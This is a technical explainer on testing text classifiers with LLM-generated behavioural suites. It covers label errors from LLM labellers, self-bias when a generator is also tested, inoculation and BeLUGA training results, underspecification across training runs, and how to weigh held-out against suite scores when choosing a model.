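An entailment model is cheaper than human checking, but Jin and colleagues' filter raised agreement with crowd workers by only about one percentage point. An LLM can apply a more detailed definition than an entailment model can. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on 7,838 LLM-written texts about identity groups. The labels agreed on 86.4% of the texts. The published counts and scores imply that GPT-5-mini labelled as hateful about 18% of the texts that humans labelled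 non-hateful, but labelled as non-hateful only about 7% of those that humans labelled hateful. Scored against GPT-5-mini's labels, a detector that reproduced the human labels exactly would therefore appear to miss about 18% of the hateful texts.

The disagreements were also uneven across the suite, affecting 6% of the texts written by GPT-3.5 and 29% of those by OPT, an older model from Meta. GPT-5-mini's F1 score for hate was 0.96 on texts about Christians but 0.75 on texts about Asian people. A tester who used these labels to check whether a detector treats groups equally could mistake the labeller's errors for the detector's.

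GPT-5-mini labelled text as hateful or non-hateful with 86.6% accuracy, the same as the best detector in the original HateBench study. If their errors were independent, that detector would score only about 77% against GPT-5-mini's labels. When a labeller is no more accurate than the classifier, its labels cannot show which of the two is right where they disagree.

A vote among several LLMs helps if they make different mistakes. If three LLMs each mislabelled 10% of cases independently, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. But LLMs often share mistakes, as the four that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck did. People should therefore check a random sample of the cases where the LLMs agree, as well as the cases where they disagree.

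### Are generated tests as hard as human-written ones?

Even with correct labels, a generated test may be easier than one written by people. Gill and colleagues recreated two datasets: CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. They collected three human answers to each valid generated question and kept only the questions on which at least two people agreed, to remove ambiguous ones. They then tested five LLMs on the original and generated versions of each dataset. The CondaQA scores are accuracies, and the DROP scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

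| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated version, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones even for ranking models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that generated tests are easier, because the CondaQA percentages appear to come from about 116 human-written questions and 59 generated ones. That gives standard errors of four or five points, so chance could explain some of the reordering.

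In most comparisons, the recruited researchers preferred GPT-4-Turbo's questions to the human-written ones, apparently because they followed the guidelines more closely. Human writers interpreted the guidelines in different ways, added flourishes, and wrote longer questions for CondaQA. That variety may be why their questions were harder.

These results concern reading comprehension. For text classification, *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a collection of 62,899 documents that 25 LLMs wrote to order. Each document has a subject from the Library of Congress Classification, which has 21 broad classes. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features scored a macro F1 of 0.88 when trained and tested on these documents. The same method scored 0.51 when trained and tested on passages from Project Gutenberg books, and 0.56 on library catalogue records. Cutting all the texts to 200 words left a similar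 gap.

One reason is that the generated documents more often contained words from their own labels. The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of them, compared with 6.1% of the book passages. To measure the effect, Bommarito deleted each document's label words, including those for its topic and genre. The average score of 21 models fell by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 points on the book passages. Deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference.

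Such clues are hard to remove without damaging the test. The LLMs had received each document's topics as exact words, and often repeated them. When Bommarito told one LLM not to use the topic words as labels, the share of documents containing them fell from 82% to 4%. But the share of documents covering their assigned topics also fell, by 11.7 percentage points, according to an independent judge that was not shown which prompt had produced each document. Similarly, a prompt that forbids obvious sentiment words such as "terrible" might produce reviews whose sentiment is unclear.

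The ranking of models was more stable than their scores. Bommarito ranked 24 pretrained embedding models by how well a logistic regression classified documents from the models' output. The rankings on the generated documents and on the books had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. With the catalogue records the correlation was 0.77, and it fell to 0.66 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.93) after Bommarito removed the three weakest models. Generated tests appear to be better at separating good models from bad ones than at ordering similar ones.

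Bommarito's experiment also differs from Li and colleagues' in its training data. Bommarito both fitted and tested the classifiers on generated documents, so the classifiers could learn how LLMs write. Li and colleagues trained on real reviews and tested on generated sentences. A classifier's rank could therefore be stable in Bommarito's design and still change in theirs.

Results for LLMs that answer questions are similarly mixed. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracies on generated and human-written questions for the main group of question writers, but only 0.28 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions, which were too easy. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five LLMs in systems that look up documents before answering. On some measures, the generated and human-written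 tests ranked the LLMs in nearly opposite orders.

### When the generator is also under test

If an LLM writes a test and then takes it, its score may be too high. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven LLMs. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven on the same test, so that an average model scores 1. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on a human-written one. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the average accuracy is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points of accuracy.

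They then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. They isolated the labels by keeping the human-written questions but using the model's own answers as labels, and the wording by having the model paraphrase the human-written questions. They isolated the choice of questions by having another LLM, o3-mini, stand in for people and rephrase and label the model's questions.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
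|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three figures add up to more than the total self-bias, so the effects overlap, but wrong labels clearly matter most. A model that mislabels a question will often make the same mistake when it answers. In the extreme case, if an LLM labelled a suite with 92.65% accuracy and then repeated all its errors as a classifier, it would score 100%, while a perfect classifier would score 92.65%.

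This would also explain why self-bias is hard to find when the labels come from elsewhere. In Gill and colleagues' study, people provided the labels, and GPT-4-Turbo came fourth out of five on the CondaQA questions it had written. In Bommarito's study, the labels came from the instructions given to the writers, and four LLMs that classified the documents showed no consistent advantage on texts from their own model family. The differences in accuracy ranged from −5.3 to +2.7 points.

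Yuan and colleagues address self-bias by using several models to generate the tests. The models combine their topic suggestions, paraphrase one another's questions and review their labels after receiving the other models' answers. The software then gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined result. This nearly eliminated the bias and raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.66 to 0.83.

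Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they test logistic regression and BERT, which were not used to generate the tests. Li and colleagues also checked Llama's original labels by hand and did not include Llama among the classifiers. The risk remains if one of the candidates is an LLM, or if a developer trains a small classifier on an LLM's labels and then uses the same LLM to label the suite. In the second case, the classifier may have learned the LLM's mistakes, which the suite would count as correct. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (2024) reports that smaller LLMs in particular are biased towards data they generated.

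Scoring generated text with a different model from the same company may not be enough to avoid favouritism. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude models that graded written answers tended to give higher marks to answers from other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. For tests of software that ranks job applicants, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends that one model write the résumés and a model from a different family score them.

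### Inoculation: training on a few of the failures

Even when a test's labels are correct, a tester still needs to know why a classifier fails it. The training data may have lacked cases like those in the test, or the model may be unable to learn them. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguishes these explanations by training the model further on a small number of cases from the difficult test, then measuring its accuracy on other cases from that test and on the original held-out data.

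| Accuracy on the difficult test | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the held-out level | Unchanged | The original training data lacked such cases |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model cannot easily learn to handle them |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their share of each label |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two neural networks that predate BERT, both trained for natural language inference, the task that entailment models perform. One difficult test added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to a sentence, because models often treated negation words as signs of contradiction. Training on 100 such cases, less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed over 90% of the gap for one model without harming its held-out accuracy. Training on misspelled sentences barely helped either model,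 even when the researchers gave one of them access to individual letters.

On a numerical reasoning test, one model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples and the other after 750, but both became much less accurate on the original data. They are unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly, and had probably learned shortcuts in the test instead. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could label more than 80% of the cases correctly. For instance, 35% of the cases contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral".

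Closing the gap without losing held-out accuracy does not prove that a model understands negation, since it could learn to ignore one fixed phrase. The method is also uninformative if nearly all the cases have the same label, because the model can learn to predict that label for them.

Wrong labels also complicate the diagnosis. If 7.35% of the labels are wrong at random, training can't be expected to raise the score above 92.65%, and the remaining gap could look like a weakness in the classifier. If an LLM consistently mislabels the cases for one functionality, the classifier can learn the wrong labels, which would close the gap but make the classifier worse. Testers should therefore check the labels before they try inoculation.

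More recent pretrained models can also lose accuracy when trained on altered examples. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes training a large RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 altered examples of a task about statements and tables. The model improved on altered examples but did worse on the original test sets.

### BeLUGA: does the training help with anything else?

Inoculation tests a model on the same kind of case it has just been trained on. Luz de Araujo and Roth designed BeLUGA to test whether the improvement extends to functionalities left out of the extra training. They trained BERT models on CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, along with a standard dataset for each task.

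They trained the models with every functionality included, then repeated the training with one functionality missing at a time, testing each model on the missing one. They did the same for whole classes of functionality, such as everything about negation, and for whole test types, such as all invariance tests. To summarise the results, they combined held-out accuracy $s_{\text{held-out}}$ with the average pass rate over all functionalities, $s_{\text{suite}}$:

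$$G = \frac{2\, s_{\text{suite}}\, s_{\text{held-out}}}{s_{\text{suite}} + s_{\text{held-out}}}$$

This average is low if either part is low. Before the extra training, the sentiment model had 91.7% held-out accuracy and a $G$ of 72.9, which implies an average pass rate of about 61%.

The table shows $G$ for models trained first on the standard dataset and then on a mixture of standard data and suite cases.

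| Task | No suite training | All functionalities in training | Tested functionality left out | Its whole class left out | Its whole test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

When training included all functionalities, $G$ rose by about 20 points on every task. Most of that improvement carried over to functionalities missing from training for sentiment, but almost none did for reading comprehension. A developer who trained on the suite and tested on other cases from the same functionalities would have seen similar gains on all three tasks.

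Training on one functionality can also make a model worse at a similar one. In one group of CheckList question pairs, such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", the questions are duplicates because the order of the names does not matter. In another group, about relations such as lying to someone, the order does matter, so the questions are not duplicates. A model trained on only one group tends to get the other wrong, because the sentences look almost the same but need opposite labels.

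When the researchers continued training the reading model on suite cases alone, the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. When they mixed in standard data, the share was 83.4%. Some of the models trained only on suite cases answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage or a full stop, and these answers also satisfied many invariance tests.

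Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques meant to improve generalisation, such as randomly switching off more of the network during training. The best averaged a $G$ of 79.2 across all tasks and conditions, compared with 78.8 for ordinary training on the mixture. They advise against training on behavioural tests for now. A developer who does so anyway needs a separate suite, with different functionalities, to measure the result.

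### What to publish with a suite score

A suite score is hard to interpret without some information about how the testers made the suite. They should publish:

- **The origin of the cases.** This includes the LLM and its version, the prompts, the number of source texts, and any rule for discarding cases. If the testers used a classifier's mistakes to select cases, they should name the classifier.
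- **The label error rate for each functionality.** They should say who checked the labels and how many cases they checked, and count errors in each direction separately. To estimate an error rate of about 7% to within two percentage points, they need a random sample of around 650 cases. A sample that size gives an overall rate, and each functionality needs its own.
- **Links between the models.** A reader needs to know whether the generator or labeller belongs to the same family as a tested classifier, or supplied any of its training data.
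- **Any training on the suite.** The testers should say whether a classifier's training data included cases from the same functionalities, templates or source texts.
- **A human-written comparison.** Scores on even a small set of human-written cases for the same functionalities would help to show whether the generated ones are unusually easy or hard.
- **The prediction for every case.** With these, other people can correct labels, recalculate scores and allow for cases that share a source.

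Testers should also disclose every functionality they tested, including those where they found nothing wrong. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) points out that each subgroup a tester examines is a separate statistical test, so some will look bad by chance. With 29 functionalities, as in HateCheck, and the usual 5% threshold, a classifier with no real weaknesses would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Rauba and colleagues therefore have an LLM propose a few plausible weaknesses, then check them against real data. In one medical example, the LLM suggested that a model would do worse on elderly patients and on patients with several illnesses. The data supported only the first suggestion, with a 19-point difference in accuracy.

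## Choosing a model when held-out and suite scores disagree

When one model leads on both held-out accuracy and suite score, as BERT did in Li and colleagues' comparison, the suite score does not change which model a developer should choose. It matters more when several candidates have nearly equal held-out accuracy, or when the suite reverses their order.

### Training the same model again

Training one network many times gives the clearest examples of near-equal held-out accuracy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out pairs, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of them.

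They then tested all 100 models on HANS, a suite that tests for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The results varied most on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that always used the shortcut would score 0% on these pairs, and one that guessed at random would score 50%.

| First sentence | Sentence it does not imply | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
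|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer." | "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists." | "The artists saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised." | "The author saw the judge." | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge." | "The athlete saw the judge." | 12% | 45% | 72% |
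| "The student was stopped by the doctor." | "The student stopped the doctor." | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

All 100 runs failed on passive sentences, so that weakness probably comes from BERT or its training data. On the other four kinds of sentence, a model's score depended heavily on chance during training.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. If a model learns a shortcut only because the procedure is underspecified, a developer who uses a suite to find a model without the shortcut can choose it without losing held-out accuracy. In the usual account, by contrast, models learn shortcuts because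 they raise held-out accuracy, so avoiding them lowers it.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times per task. On MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their ranking on held-out data was a poor guide to their ranking on targeted tests, with rank correlations of 0.07 for HANS, 0.17 and 0.09 for two tests that add an irrelevant negation, and about 0.4 for two tests with spelling errors. Models that did well on one kind of targeted test did not usually do well on the others, so a tester cannot find a generally robust model by testing a single functionality.

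The models also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. On a task that required choosing which person a pronoun referred to, all 100 models had accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers measured how much more readily each model linked an occupation to "she" than to "he". The correlation between this measure and the share of women in the occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Both the pretraining run and the fine-tuning run affected the correlation, so some of this variation is already present in the pretrained models that developers download.

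Low correlations are partly unavoidable when held-out scores span only one percentage point, because much of a difference that small is noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning the standard BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. Choosing the 15% of runs with the best validation scores raised the average test score by only 0.09 points. Validation scores were a better guide to test scores for the larger BERT, which varied far more between runs.

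Random variation also affects comparisons between architectures. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on all five kinds of HANS pair had a standard deviation of 12 points. If a tester compared two single runs of the same procedure, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2}$, or about 17 points. Comparing averages of ten runs each would reduce this to about 5 points. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend treating a result on a targeted test as applying to one trained model, not to its architecture. A developer who only needs a model to deploy can test that model, but has to test again after retraining.

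Logistic regression largely avoids the problem. With the usual penalty on large weights, its training objective has a single best solution, so repeated training on the same reviews gives nearly the same classifier. Li and colleagues report only one trained version of BERT, so we don't know how much its scores on the review suite would vary between training runs.

### When held-out accuracy ranks models well

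Across models that differ more widely, held-out accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on data from another source, or shifted accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, including logistic regression and random forests as well as neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its shifted accuracy after applying the probit transformation, which converts an accuracy to a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points lay close to a straight line:

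$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{held-out}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the transformation, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given pair of data sources. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models for a widely used set of small photographs and a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% for satellite images. Changing a model's size, settings or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely away from it. Shifted accuracy was often much lower than held-out accuracy, but the models' ranking changed little.

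All of these tasks used images, and some were still exceptions. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

Li and colleagues' four review classifiers fit the pattern closely. After the same transformation, a line fitted to their scores on held-out reviews and on the extended suite explains 99.8% of the variation. Its slope is about 3, so small differences in held-out accuracy correspond to large differences on the suite. But four points in two clusters are too few to establish a trend.

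Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked for the same relationship in text. They varied a model's size, number of training steps, amount of training data and number of adjustable parameters, then tested each version on three other datasets per task. For sentiment, accuracy on all three datasets rose linearly with held-out accuracy. The same was true for recognising names and for most of the toxicity tests.

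The drop in accuracy still depended on where the test data came from. A T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but only 49.9% on tweets. All three datasets included a neutral class.

### When the ranking fails

Other text tasks showed different patterns. In question answering, early gains in held-out performance brought little improvement on the other datasets, but later gains brought a great deal. In natural language inference, accuracy on the other datasets first fell as held-out accuracy rose, then recovered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as word overlap between two sentences, and later learn more of the actual task.

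Models with higher held-out accuracy did consistently worse on one toxicity test, which researchers made by automatically altering comments to fool a model. The researchers suggest that the alterations may have removed shortcuts the more accurate models relied on. But choosing examples that fool one model could also lower the scores of similar models.

A trend within one family of models is also weak evidence about how different families compare. GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned for the task, labelled 85.6% of the Amazon reviews correctly, 5 points below T5. On DynaSent, a collection of deliberately difficult sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 74.5% and T5 scored 47.4%. Both models are old, but a developer choosing between a fine-tuned classifier and an LLM could see the same reversal today.

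An average over a shifted test set can also hide a large group of cases on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 710 language models to detect toxic comments, then searched the 52,823 shifted test comments for the largest such group. It contained about 25,000 comments, nearly half. In chest X-rays, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test set was +0.86 overall but −0.60 on a group containing 77% of the images. Accuracy on the remaining images evidently rose steeply enough with held-out accuracy to outweigh the decline.

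Groups chosen for difficulty showed correlations near zero, so these groups are not just the hardest examples. The researchers also searched with some of the models and checked the result on others. However, the search looked for the most unfavourable examples, and a negative correlation does not measure how much accuracy falls. If the better models lose half a point on 25,000 comments and gain five on the rest, it still makes sense to choose by held-out score for most purposes.

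Experiments with known shortcuts produce the largest reversals. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across training environments. Ordinary training had higher held-out accuracy in all nine text experiments, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the researchers inverted the shortcut so that it pointed to the wrong label, ordinary training did worse in all of them, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Complete inversion is an extreme test, because shortcuts in real data more often weaken or disappear.

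Poor training data can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that mislabelled training examples combined with many irrelevant features can make held-out and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions. A strong positive correlation between the two can also mislead. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) turned census records into text and trained classifiers on an LLM's numerical representation of it. Some classifiers gave every person the same label, and including these made held-out accuracy look like a better predictor of shifted accuracy than it was.

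Much of the disagreement between the two positions arises from how much the candidate models differ in accuracy. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from very weak to excellent, and a 20-point lead usually holds on new data. McCoy and colleagues' models were within 1.2 points of one another, and developers often choose between finalists that are about as close. Developers can therefore reasonably use held-out accuracy to eliminate weak models, then compare the finalists on a suite.

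Data from another source cannot always replace the suite in that comparison. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that, in question answering, performance on some datasets of this kind depended little on whether a model used known shortcuts.

### Weighting the scores by the share of traffic

When a suite reverses the order of two finalists, the choice depends on how many real inputs resemble the suite. If that share is $\lambda$ and the rest resemble the held-out data, expected accuracy is

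$$A(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{held-out}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{suite}}$$

Suppose model X leads by $\Delta_h$ on held-out data and model Y leads by $\Delta_s$ on the suite. Their expected accuracies are equal when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\Delta_h}{\Delta_h + \Delta_s}$$

T5 led GPT-3.5 by 5.3 points on Amazon reviews, but GPT-3.5 led by 27.1 points on DynaSent. If traffic were a mix of these two kinds of text, GPT-3.5 would make fewer mistakes once more than 16% of it resembled DynaSent (5.3/(5.3 + 27.1)). The threshold is 22% with tweets in place of DynaSent, and 74% with short extracts from movie reviews, where GPT-3.5 led by only 1.9 points.

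For the shortcut experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the ranges imply that the more robust model breaks even when the shortcut points to the wrong label in somewhere between 4% and 63% of cases. A developer needs to know how often that will happen to judge whether robustness is worth a few points of held-out accuracy.

On Li and colleagues' reviews, no value of $\lambda$ makes LightGBM more accurate than BERT. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the extended suite, the expected accuracies are

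$$\text{LightGBM: } 0.8\times 91.66\% + 0.2\times 74.73\% = 88.3\%$$

$$\text{BERT: } 0.8\times 95.83\% + 0.2\times 95.79\% = 95.8\%$$

The gap grows from 4.2 points on held-out reviews to 7.5 points.

The formula assumes that the suite's cases are about as difficult as the traffic they represent. If the held-out reviews already include similar inputs, the formula also counts those inputs twice, so $\lambda$ should be only the share beyond what the held-out data contain.

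To estimate $\lambda$, a developer could read a random sample of 500 recent inputs. If 100 of them resemble the suite, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The developer could then label those 100 inputs and test the finalists on them, which would give better evidence than testing on the generated cases.

### Adding the costs of errors and serving

A more accurate classifier is worth its extra serving cost if the errors it avoids would have cost more. Suppose that an error costs $e$ and that the more accurate model costs $\Delta C$ more to run per input. The developer should choose it if

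$$e\,\big[A_{\text{better}}(\lambda) - A_{\text{cheaper}}(\lambda)\big] > \Delta C$$

Serving costs depend on hardware and volume, so the prices here are invented. Suppose BERT costs $200 more than LightGBM per million reviews. With $\lambda = 0.2$, BERT makes about 75,500 fewer errors per million, so it is worth the extra cost if an error costs more than 0.26 cents. With held-out accuracy alone, the break-even point is 0.48 cents. The suite therefore changes the choice only if an error costs between 0.26 and 0.48 cents. At 0.3 cents per error, BERT is worth the extra cost once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15.

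Logistic regression is a better cheap alternative than LightGBM because it scored higher on both tests. The next table compares all four classifiers at $\lambda = 0.2$. The last three columns give the total cost per million reviews, including the cost of errors.

| Classifier | Expected accuracy | Assumed serving cost | Error costs 0.1 cents | Error costs 0.5 cents | Error costs 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
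| LightGBM | 88.3% | $10 | $127 | $596 | $2,355 |
| Logistic regression | 90.8% | $10 | $102 | $472 | $1,860 |
| DistilBERT | 95.0% | $110 | $160 | $362 | $1,118 |
| BERT | 95.8% | $210 | $252 | $419 | $1,046 |

Logistic regression is the cheapest choice if an error costs less than 0.24 cents, DistilBERT if it costs between 0.24 and 1.16 cents, and BERT if it costs more. Held-out accuracy alone would put the thresholds at 0.43 and 1.54 cents. The upper threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of less than one point between BERT and DistilBERT.

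Uncertainty in the suite scores has a limited effect: at $\lambda = 0.2$, a 3-point error in a suite score changes expected accuracy by only 0.6 points. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If missing a complaint does more harm than flagging a compliment, the developer should calculate the two kinds of error separately.

### Minimum pass marks for each functionality

Sometimes good results on common inputs cannot make up for failure on a rare type, for example if a moderation system removes posts that condemn hate speech. The developer can then set a minimum pass rate on the test cases for that type, reject every model below it, and choose the cheapest or most accurate of the rest.

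Each pass mark needs a second one for similar cases with the opposite label, as SiftNinja's high score on negated hate showed. Developers should set the marks before seeing the results, because they may be tempted to lower a mark that their preferred model has just missed.

Pass marks are more reliable when each functionality has more test cases. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and each functionality has 100 independent cases. A classifier whose true accuracy on a functionality is 85% passes about 10% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 93% fails about 9% of the time. With 29 functionalities, a classifier that is 93% accurate on every one has only a 6% chance of passing them all. With 400 cases each, that chance rises to about 75%. Developers should therefore reserve pass marks for a few functionalities where failure would be serious, and write many varied cases for those.

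### Cases kept unseen during development

Because of underspecification, a developer may be able to improve a model simply by training it several times and keeping the run that does best on the suite. On McCoy and colleagues' difficult sentence pairs, the best of 20 runs would score about 50%, compared with an average of 28%, with almost no change in held-out accuracy. But 50% is only the level of guessing, so a developer who needs a model that handles such sentences has to change the training data or the model.

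The winning model's score is too high on the cases used to select it, whether they come from the suite or a held-out test set. Suppose 20 runs all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 100 cases. The best will score about 96% by luck, then about 90% on new cases. Runs of the same model tend to share errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Scores also become too high when developers read the failures and adjust the training data or the decision threshold until the score improves.

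Developers should divide the suite before they start. They can use one part freely to find faults and choose between models, and keep the other unseen until they have made the final choice. All cases from the same template or source review should go in the same part. Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest that the unseen part should also include some functionalities that are missing from the first.

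An unseen part of the suite can serve as a final test only once. If the chosen model fails and the developers use the failures to repair it, they need new cases for the next final test. An LLM can write these from reviews that were not used for the earlier cases. The old cases are still useful for checking that old faults have not returned in later versions.

### Model validation in banks

Li, Singh and Joshi worked in the model risk management group at Wells Fargo, a large US bank. Banks check their models before and during use. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can act on unsafe practices or violations of law resulting from poor model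 management. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would probably apply to a large bank's LightGBM or BERT classifier but not to the LLM that writes the test cases. Its examples of testing include using data outside the training sample and data from a different period, such as the later reviews that Li and colleagues used. Under the guidance, a bank may need to adjust or rebuild a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds. A bank could include pass marks for functionalities among those thresholds, but the guidance does not require it to. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about banks' AI models, including generative and agentic ones.
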